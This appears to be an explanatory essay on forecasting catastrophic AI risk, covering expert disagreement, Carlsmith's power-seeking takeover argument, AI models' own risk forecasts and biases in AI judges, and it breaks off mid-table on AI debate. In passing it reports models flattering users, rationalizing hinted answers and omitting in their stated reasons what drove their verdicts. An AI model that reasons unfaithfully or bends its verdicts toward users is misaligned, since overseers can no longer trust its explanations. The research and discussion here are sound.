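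The skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but thought it would take another 350 years to take charge. To explain the gap, they argued that the remaining 5% of tasks might matter a great deal, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to use what they had built. They gave a 20% chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 but that it wouldn't be widely used, compared with 4% among the concerned.

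The two groups agree less than the 30% and 40% figures suggest. The set of harms includes deliberate misuse of AI by people, such as a worldwide surveillance state, which the skeptics thought at least as likely as the concerned group did. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI deliberately causes extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the skeptics' was about 0.02%. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast events several centuries ahead. But the answers show that "skeptic" is a misleading name for some participants. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

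The definition of existential catastrophe also affects the comparison. Apart from extinction, it covered only a collapse lasting at least a million years. A commenter on the announcement objected that AI could take permanent control while the economy grew and many people survived, and said that about three quarters of the risk they expected was of this kind. A broader definition narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

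### Multiplying the steps

The two groups also differed over what counts as good evidence, and not only about AI. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Skeptics thought such arguments rarely hold up in practice.

There is a simple mathematical case for the skeptics' view. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and each has a 90% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is:

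0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

If each of six steps has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 12%. An argument can therefore seem convincing at every step and still have a conclusion that is probably false. Small errors also compound, since using 90% instead of 70% for each step makes the result more than four times as high.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six steps of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which is probably the best-known attempt to put numbers on the argument. In outline, people become able to build AI that plans and acts strategically by 2070; they have strong incentives to build it; making it safe turns out to be much harder than making it merely attractive to use; some of these systems seek power in harmful ways; they end up disempowering humanity; and this is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimates for the steps gave:

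0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith later raised the overall figure to more than 10%. One of the skeptics in the 2023 project estimated the risk directly at 0.2%, but got an answer about a hundred times lower by working through Carlsmith's questions. The skeptic decided that they had been "hedging up" and halved the direct estimate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is often a mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost anything looks improbable if someone divides it into enough stages and gives each a moderate probability. Yudkowsky's example is a 2015 article in which the political forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage implied about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the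 nomination.

According to Yudkowsky, people rarely imagine properly what the world would be like if the earlier stages had already happened. A candidate who has survived three stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought, so the later ones should get higher probabilities. Suppose the first of six steps has a 70% chance, but each later step has a 90% chance once the previous ones have happened. The total is then 41%, not 12%:

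0.7 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

People are also reluctant to say that any stage is nearly certain, and they tend to leave out other routes to the same result. If there were three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 12% chance, the chance of at least one would be 32%:

1 − 0.88³ ≈ 32%

These are real errors, but a careful forecaster can avoid them and still get a low probability. Yudkowsky also chose Trump's nomination because the multiplication had failed there, and one such case doesn't show how often people are right to conclude from a long list of conditions that something is unlikely.

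Giving a reason to doubt a particular step is a better way to criticize a long argument than pointing out that it has six steps, which can be true of good and bad arguments alike. The philosopher David Thorstad gives such reasons in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human intelligence. He argues that good ideas usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. People can check objections like these against the history of technology and the progress of AI.

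The concerned group could also use the skeptics' arithmetic. Several of them thought survival required many things to go right. If six things must go right, each with a 90% chance, humanity has a 53% chance of surviving and a 47% chance of catastrophe. One participant called the two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Multiplying probabilities can make catastrophe seem unlikely or likely, depending on which outcome people assume will happen by default, and it doesn't establish which assumption is right.

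### Choosing a comparison

The skeptics based their assumption on the past. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, societies usually change slowly, and earlier fears about technology have mostly come to nothing. Concerned participants also drew on the past, but they compared AI to a new species rather than a new technology. On most continents, many large mammals died out when humans arrived, so the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been bad for the others.

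The concerned group therefore used base rates too. One member lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that our species' record of wiping out other human species was less bleak than they had thought. The skeptics needed theory to explain why machines that outperform people at nearly every mental task should be grouped with earlier technologies.

A commenter on the announcement suggested that the concerned group's arguments might be long because of the position it was defending. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the historical record, but someone who expects a break with the past has to explain how it will happen. Another commenter accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, regardless of why they are long. If such an argument doesn't persuade careful people who have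 spent many hours on it, its supporters should trust it less.

Karnofsky had described a similar contrast in *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014), an essay about decisions such as where to give money. Sequence thinking means following a single chain of reasoning to its conclusion. Cluster thinking means considering a question from several angles and limiting the influence of any that might be badly wrong, however dramatic its conclusion. He preferred sequence thinking for generating and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking for making the final decision.

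Combining several angles doesn't necessarily favour the skeptics, at least when the question is one of probability. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the concerned group's reasoning is sound, in which case the risk is 20%, and that otherwise there is no risk at all. The skeptic's estimate should be 1%:

0.05 × 20% = 1%

An estimate of 0.12% implies that the other side has at most a 0.6% chance of being right. That is very confident disagreement with people who have studied the subject for years. A skeptic can reply that many groups have made elaborate predictions of doom, and that giving each a 1 in 20 chance would add up to an absurd total. This is a good reason to give most such predictions very little weight, but it is less convincing here because the skeptics accepted the early steps of the argument, giving a 90% chance to powerful AI by 2100.

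### Bias, starting points or selection

Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much these opinions came from explicit arguments, and mention motivated reasoning as one alternative. A commenter on the announcement thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased, because its members may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters also have something at stake, because their reputation depends on methods that may not suit this question.

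Even without bias, different starting points could explain why participants' views didn't move, as they can in disputes about climate change. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence that multiplied the odds of catastrophe by about 208. Eight weeks of discussion produced few new facts about AI, and most participants had already heard the main arguments. Motivated reasoning could still have shaped their starting points years earlier.

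Selection explains part of the gap. The skeptics qualified by giving estimates below 1% in a tournament where they had already spent months hearing the other side, so anyone the arguments had persuaded was already ruled out. In the concerned group, people who find the arguments convincing are more likely to become AI safety researchers. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics replied in the comments that the result was still informative, because people chosen for low estimates could have moved up by a few points if closer study had exposed holes in their thinking. That is true, but it also applies to the concerned group, which moved down mostly because of the news.

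A few of the results don't fit simple loyalty to a side. Six of the concerned group said they would be less worried about catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, while five said they would be more worried. One would then put the risk at 1%, because such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI. Another would put it at 60%, because the growth would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. People who only wanted to defend a high estimate would have had little reason to split.

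The two sides also show little sign of wanting different things. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral values. It traces the disagreement about existential risk mainly to premises about causes, particularly whether people can design a complex system's behaviour or whether it emerges in ways they can't control. But podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and people who reason from their wishes will still present their case in terms of cause and effect.

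Better studies could separate these explanations. To measure selection, researchers could recruit people with no settled opinion, randomly assign which side's case they study first, and record their final views. They could also test whether concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. As one commenter pointed out, people who trust such arguments only about AI may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

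The project also makes it possible to test for motivated reasoning, because participants wrote down in advance how they would respond to particular events. In 2030, researchers can compare those promises with what the participants do. Some participants will break their promises for ordinary reasons. Concerned participants had mostly said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several lowered their estimates within weeks because politicians were paying attention. A skeptic who promised to become more worried if AI passed a test may also reasonably object that it passed "only barely". But promises broken for ordinary reasons should be about as common whether the news is welcome or not. If people break their promises mostly when events go against their side, motivated reasoning would be the more likely explanation.

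## AI forecasts of catastrophic risk

Researchers can't raise or lower a person's reasoning ability, so most of the studies so far compare different people. AI models are easier to study because a researcher can put the same question to weak and strong models, let one model reason for longer, and repeat the question as often as needed. The best AI systems also now forecast about as accurately as the best people, at least on questions whose answers are soon known.

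### Catching up with superforecasters

A model can appear to predict an event when its training data included the outcome. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models 568 settled forecasting questions and flagged 27% as probably leaked because all three models were right and almost certain. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting, avoids this problem by using only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates its "dataset" questions from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

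*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, then GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model produce the final number.

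In the institute's test of whether each system was as accurate as superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi but only about 0.15 for the other two companies' systems. Those systems may well be slightly less accurate than superforecasters, even though the difference was not statistically significant.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but teamwork and frequent updating were associated with better scores in the Good Judgment Project. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the questions rely heavily on data, which suits machines, and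 that AI developers get several attempts.

*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) identifies another weakness. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a system can do well by copying it. By August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Human extinction has no comparable market price, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

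AI systems have also competed with people in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament. A system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer cup, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI is as good as people.

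De Neufville attributes the systems' success more to speed than to judgment. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take a person a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and it can look for a base rate for almost every part of a question. That advantage should shrink on speculative risks, because there is much less information about them to look up.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) asked a longer-range question, whether the US rate of respiratory infections such as colds will halve by 2040. A system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. FutureSearch's system justified its low figure by listing things that would all have to go right, including new treatments, regulatory approval and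 wide adoption. Skeptics make the same kind of argument about AI catastrophe.

The three forecasts agree closely, but nobody can check their accuracy before 2040. In mathematics, by contrast, proof-checking software verified AI results line by line in 2026, so mathematicians didn't have to rely on the AI's past record.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a website that tracks AI forecasts of catastrophe. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, with at most one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

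Each week, every model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) chooses its own web searches, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the main sources. The outlook reports the median, which for four forecasts is halfway between the middle two.

The questions cover periods ranging from the next six months to the rest of the century. Some are about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity, from any cause or from AI specifically, and one is about humanity losing control of its future through AI. Others are about whether the total harm from AI incidents, cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and misaligned AI will reach various levels of severity. A level can be reached through deaths, or through equivalent illness or economic damage, so 100,000 deaths count the same as $220 billion in losses.

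The table compares the estimates of 10 September 2026 for a catastrophe caused by AI with the human estimates from the institute's expert panel and its 2022 tournament:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

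The models' estimates are well above the current panel's and very close to those of the 2022 experts, many of whom came from a movement concerned about the risk. People in that movement have written a lot about AI catastrophe, so a model that searches the web for this subject will probably find their work.

Different expectations about AI progress could also explain the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to imagine either slow progress, with AI still only a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and 5% and 10% with rapid progress. The AI models' forecasts of 6% and 12.3% are close to the experts' figures for rapid progress, so the disagreement may be more about how soon powerful AI will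 arrive than about how dangerous it would be.

The models' median forecasts pass two basic tests of coherence. They rise with time, and at every date the median for an AI catastrophe is lower than the median for a catastrophe from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the medians for any cause as 1.1% by 2030, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100. But medians can pass these tests even if one of the four models fails them.

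The yearly risks that the medians imply are stranger. If there has been no AI catastrophe by the end of 2050, for example, the chance of one in the following fifty years is:

1 − (1 − 0.123) ÷ (1 − 0.06) ≈ 6.7%, or about 0.14% a year

The same calculation gives about 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050. The models' median for the next twelve months is 0.01%, which leaves about 0.14% a year for the rest of the period to 2030. Together, the forecasts imply that the annual risk rises about fourteenfold after the first year, doubles after 2030, and halves after 2050. This pattern could be right if dangerous AI is a few years away and people later learn to control it. It could also result from the models answering each date as a separate question and giving a number that sounds reasonable for it.

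### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Four models are too few to show whether stronger ones give higher estimates. Their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median is 6%, so the other two both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, and Opus 5 is the outlier.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used a much larger sample of 241 models, none with web access. Kauk asked them a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, about the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kauk asked each model the question five times at every level of reasoning it offered.

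The models' median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question gave a median estimate of 5%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (pieces of text) gave about 7%, and one priced at $16 gave about 13%. Price is only a rough guide to capability, but this is the best evidence that stronger models give higher estimates. Newer models, which also tend to be stronger, did not give higher estimates, but their estimates varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among later ones.

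Letting a model reason for longer made almost no difference to its estimate. This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing cheap and expensive models does, because only the amount of reasoning changes. Longer reasoning did make models less certain. The upper end of their 90% range was 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting than at the medium setting. That seems sensible, since longer reasoning provides no new evidence about the future but may bring up more ways the estimate could be wrong.

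Kauk thinks the 10% probably reflects what people have written, adjusted by the training companies use to shape their models' behaviour. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Differences from one run to the next made up nearly half of the variation among single answers, so asking a chatbot once for the chance of extinction gives a partly random number.

Weak evidence also suggests that the models respond too little to severity. In the 2022 tournament, experts thought AI was four times as likely to kill 10% of humanity by 2100 as to cause extinction by then, and superforecasters thought it was between five and six times as likely. Kauk's models gave a 10% probability to extinction or disempowerment, nearly as high as the probability the outlook's models gave to the deaths of 10% of humanity. But Kauk used different models, and Kauk's question had no deadline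 and included outcomes in which nobody dies. The outlook's questions about several levels of harm allow a better test.

### When capability makes forecasts worse

More capable models are usually better forecasters, but *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found an exception that may matter for AI risk. It occurs when growth has been accelerating and may suddenly stop.

The researchers first had about 28 models forecast events in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations expand and sometimes collapse. More capable models made better forecasts over the shortest period, with a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy, but worse ones over the longest (−0.42). They also made worse forecasts of simulated epidemics (−0.62), in which cases grew exponentially until public health measures cut them. When the researchers used series that grew in a straight line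 before falling, more capable models did better (0.61), so the sudden fall was not enough to make their forecasts worse. More capable models also did worse on real data about measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation.

The models could usually recognize that growth might stop. When Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, its output mentioned that a currency reform could stabilize them, but its forecasts still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the data were about removed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

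Yes-or-no questions can hide errors in forecasts of extreme outcomes. Suppose two forecasters both give a 40% chance that a disease will infect more than 1,000 people, and it infects 500. Both get a Brier score of 0.16, even if one put the plausible upper limit at 2,000 cases and the other at 2 million. Merrill and colleagues therefore used a score that in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. In the Freeciv game, more capable models did worse on this score over the longest period but better on yes-or-no questions. ForecastBench has used only yes-or-no questions, although the institute planned to introduce range questions in autumn 2026.

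AI abilities have been growing quickly, and how dangerous AI becomes depends partly on whether that growth continues. A model that extrapolates the trend too readily would overestimate the danger if progress stalls. The Automated AI Risk Outlook chooses its models by general capability rather than forecasting record, so it could be favoring those most prone to this error. But newer models may have overcome the problem. The most capable model in the study scored 155 on the Epoch index, while the outlook's models forecast a top score of 176 by March 2027.

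### What agreement among models is worth

How much averaging improves forecasts depends on how similar the forecasters' errors are. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and unbiased, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, the expected squared error of their average, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is:

r + (1 − r) ÷ n

With four forecasters and a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.40, so averaging removes 60% of the squared error. With a correlation of 0.77, it is 0.77 + 0.23 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.83, and averaging removes only 17%. The table shows how many fully independent forecasters each group is worth:

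| Forecasters | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 241 | 241 | 4.9 | 1.3 |

Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. All three tended to overestimate how likely events were.

The contrast between models and people is probably exaggerated. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. The figures for people also come from other research. But even if the true correlation among models were 0.5, Kauk's 241 models would be equivalent to only about two independent forecasters.

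Combining models has the same weakness on other kinds of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that combining a set of infectious disease models would have improved accuracy by 97% if their errors had been independent and unbiased, but the actual improvement was 34%.

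*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, as do models from the same developer. The growing agreement among newer models in Kauk's study is therefore weak evidence that they are getting closer to the truth. The Automated AI Risk Outlook launched with two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, all able to search the same web, so its forecasts may also share errors. The disagreement between Opus 5 and the other three may be more informative than agreement, because a reader could compare their rationales and look for the step where they differ.

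### Questions unlike those on the benchmark

In the 2022 tournament, people's short-range accuracy had no clear link to their estimates of extinction risk, so an AI system's good record on short-range questions may also be weak evidence of its accuracy on long-range ones. Alexander (2026) uses conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute to list, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, types of question on which AI forecasters' skill is still unproven.

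The first is conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. When the institute tested AI models about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The researchers expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters.

The Automated AI Risk Outlook uses such forecasts to link risk to AI progress. Each model predicts the top score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then estimates the risk if progress is faster or slower than it predicted. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. An increase is plausible, and the expert panel also gave higher risks for faster progress, but the models may lack the skill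 needed to estimate its size.

Causal questions are even harder. A conditional forecast that catastrophe is more likely if governments restrict AI could be correct even if restrictions make people safer, because governments may restrict AI only once it has become visibly dangerous. Policymakers need to know what difference the restrictions would make, but no one can observe what would have happened without them. The institute is studying this problem with the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the results differ. However, good judgment about the game may not carry over to governments.

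The third type is forecasts of AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, shortly before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, they gave it only a 5% chance of doing so that year. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to didn't think this problem was specific to AI.

If AI forecasters still underestimate AI progress, their estimates of catastrophic risk are probably too low, at least for the next few decades. If they extend rapid growth too far, as they did with hyperinflation, their estimates could be too high. A model could also make both mistakes, at different dates. Its ForecastBench score would not show which mistake affects its estimate of the risk by 2100 more.

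## AI models as judges of contested claims

People also ask AI models to judge whether a claim is true or which of two arguments is better. Researchers call a model in this role an AI judge. Developers use these judgments to train other models, so a biased judge can pass its bias on to those models.

The theory of identity protection doesn't apply directly to an AI judge, because it has no friends or job to lose by holding an unpopular opinion. But it was trained on text by people with loyalties, and it may have learned their habits of argument.

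### Models with and without a political identity

Researchers can tell a model to answer as a certain kind of person, known as a persona. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Saloni Dash and colleagues (2025) in which models given personas, such as one with a political affiliation, showed biases similar to human motivated reasoning. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models answering as a neutral social media user generally didn't endorse messages that used persuasion techniques. Giving the models left-wing and right-wing personas made their endorsements differ more, especially on those messages.

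Pate and colleagues tested ten models from five developers without a persona, repeating four studies of political opinion that had 8,558 human participants in total. In one of the original studies, people read about an American energy law. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation afterwards moved closer to their party's position. Others expected to have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to encourage accuracy but made no difference.

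The models did not follow the human pattern. Pate and colleagues ranked the versions of each experiment by average answer, then compared the human ranking with each model's. Their measure is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Only three models answered often enough to be compared on all four studies, and they averaged 0.24, 0.22 and 0.17. Four of the five reasoning models (those that work through a problem in writing before answering) gave too few answers in at least two studies, so the comparison provides little evidence about them.

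The two sets of results fit together if the loyalty comes from the persona. Asking people to justify their party affiliation reminds them which side they are on, but a model without a persona has no side. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that people decide how to act by asking "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" A persona changes who "I" refers to. However, in one of the studies, Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic descriptions and the human pattern still didn't appear, so a persona evidently doesn't always produce it.

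A model given a persona can produce biased answers without having a motive. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that scores on reasoning problems were 33% lower on average when the persona was a physically disabled person than when it was an able-bodied one. Neither persona would have a reason to want a low score, so the model was probably imitating a stereotype. A model with a partisan persona may likewise be imitating what it has read about partisans.

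### Other sources of bias

A model without a persona can still lean to one side because of its training. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave a 62-statement political questionnaire to eight models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. They varied the wording, language, answer format and order of the options, because the answers from a single run can reflect a quirk of the question rather than an opinion. The larger models leaned towards the libertarian left. A common explanation is that the people who rate answers during training pass on their own preferences.

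Developers also train models to give answers that users like, which may make the models less likely to contradict people. According to *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), models often fail to reject political questions that contain a false assumption. To measure how far instructions can push a model to agree with a statement, Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". Support for a statement about astrology rose by an average of 1.2 steps on a four-step scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and it rose in all twelve model versions tested. Because the models were following an instruction, the result doesn't measure flattery alone, but it suggests that a user can push a model towards a verdict without offering evidence.

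Models may also prefer their own writing. Pate and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues that found models can recognise text they have written and rate it more favourably. This is a problem whenever a model judges its own answer against another model's.

Developers' choices of training data and methods can give their models different leanings. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the smallest Llama 3.1 model leaned towards "yes" on all but one test question before it was trained to follow instructions, while another developer's model, OLMo, leaned strongly towards "no". The most consistent bias was against the statement that digitalization offers significantly more opportunities than risks. A judge with that bias might be too receptive to warnings about a new technology.

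AI judges have some biases that are unrelated to the subject they are judging. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists studies in which judges favoured an answer because of its position, or were swayed by fake references and elaborate formatting. One test of six such biases found signs of them in about 40% of comparisons. These cues could have more influence on questions about speculative risks, where a judge can't check an argument's conclusion against a known answer.

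### Larger models

More capable models are not clearly less biased. Debevc and colleagues measured the share of each model's answers that pointed towards the libertarian left, where 50% means no consistent direction. On economic statements, the share rose from 50% for the smallest Gemma model to 71% for the largest, and from 55% to 67% in the Qwen family. Results for social statements were similar. The smallest Gemma model scored as centrist only because its answers had no consistent relationship to the content of the statements.

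*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* reports the opposite, with larger Llama 3.1 models showing weaker biases. The two studies used different models, questions and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both asked mainly for opinions, and a model, like a person, can have a consistent political leaning and still judge facts fairly.

### More time to reason

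Researchers can test the effect of reasoning more directly by switching it on and off. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 managerial decisions. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in something irrelevant, such as an arbitrary number or whether the options were described as gains or losses. The bias score was the difference between a model's answers to the two versions, as a share of the whole scale.

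Reasoning models were slightly more biased than similar models without reasoning, but the difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157). Allowing more reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias in any model, but the models didn't always use the extra tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and the Claude model never averaged more than 620. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of turning reasoning on than about the effect of very long reasoning.

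Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, found that reasoning made AI models' predictions less consistent across sex and race. They asked three models to predict income, reoffending or credit card default from short descriptions of people. Each description was paired with another that differed only in the person's sex or race, so the two predictions should have matched. Among 41,404 pairs, the predictions differed in 688 (1.7%) without reasoning and 3,576 (8.6%) with it. Reasoning fixed 620 mismatches and created 3,508 new ones.

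This doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning makes models more prejudiced. The overall difference between the sexes or races grew in four of the nine tests, shrank in four and hardly changed in one. Long reasoning may instead magnify any small change in wording, so that two nearly identical descriptions lead to different conclusions. To check this, researchers could change a meaningless detail, such as a reference number, and count how often the prediction changes.

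Other tests favour reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges' verdicts before and after changes that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of two answers. On a difficult set of chat responses, reasoning made the verdicts 5 to 12 percentage points more consistent, depending on the type of bias. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional stories had no reliable effect on the decisions of two reasoning models, although the margins of error were about 10 points either way.

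*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) helps to explain the mixed results. It describes a test in which AI judges were falsely told that most people favoured the wrong answer. Reasoning models resisted this somewhat better than other models on factual questions, but no better on questions of preference. Reasoning may reduce bias mainly when there is something to check, as in the logic problems on which more intelligent people show less belief bias. Most disputes about speculative risks offer much less to check.

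### Drifting towards the first answer

The closest test to a contested claim comes from He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*. It relies on a rule that also applied to the skeptics in the 2023 exchange on AI risk: people who expect to become more worried should already be more worried. A good reasoner's changes of mind should therefore be unpredictable from the starting belief. The researchers fitted this equation to many questions at once:

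Change in belief = constant + M × starting belief

M should be zero. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise further than beliefs that start low, so the model is drifting towards its first answer.

The researchers tested six models with three sets of instructions on three kinds of question, and M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations when the models reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for decisions about whether to accept a scientific paper, and 0.103 for opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Suppose a model starts at 80% on one opinion and 20% on another. With an M of 0.103, its belief in the first should rise by about 6 points more than its belief in the second in a single step of reasoning:

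0.103 × (80 − 20) ≈ 6

Telling the models to think critically barely helped. Across all the tests, M averaged 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none.

Kevin Dorst would object that predictable drift can be rational when evidence is hard to interpret. A more ordinary objection is that a model that starts with cautious wording and then gives a firmer answer will produce a positive M, even if the caution was excessive and the firmer answer is better. Forecasts can be checked against outcomes, and combinations with more predictable drift tended to have worse Brier scores, so the drift probably wasn't just justified confidence. Opinions from the forum, where M was highest, can't be checked this way.

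*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example of a model, gpt-oss-20b, becoming more confident without learning anything new. It went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005". It also made up details that supported wrong answers.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

An AI judge's written reasons may not mention what determined its verdict. Kraishan cites experiments in which researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed a reasoning model's answer, the model mentioned the hint less than half the time. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) reports that researchers could tell from a model's internal activity, before it had written any reasoning, that it was going to justify the answer hinted at in the question.

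Kunda described people as looking for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and a model's explanation can be persuasive in the same way. Reading the explanation more carefully may not reveal a bias in the verdict. Removing the suspected influence and checking whether the verdict changes is more informative.

### Debates between AI models

Another approach is to have two AI models argue opposite sides while a person or a third model judges. Supporters hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose.

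Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on 121 claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 skeptics. The participants judged whether a claim was true, questioned the AI models over three rounds, and judged it again. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim, and in others a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time. The models could cite reference sources. The table shows how often people were right:

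| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
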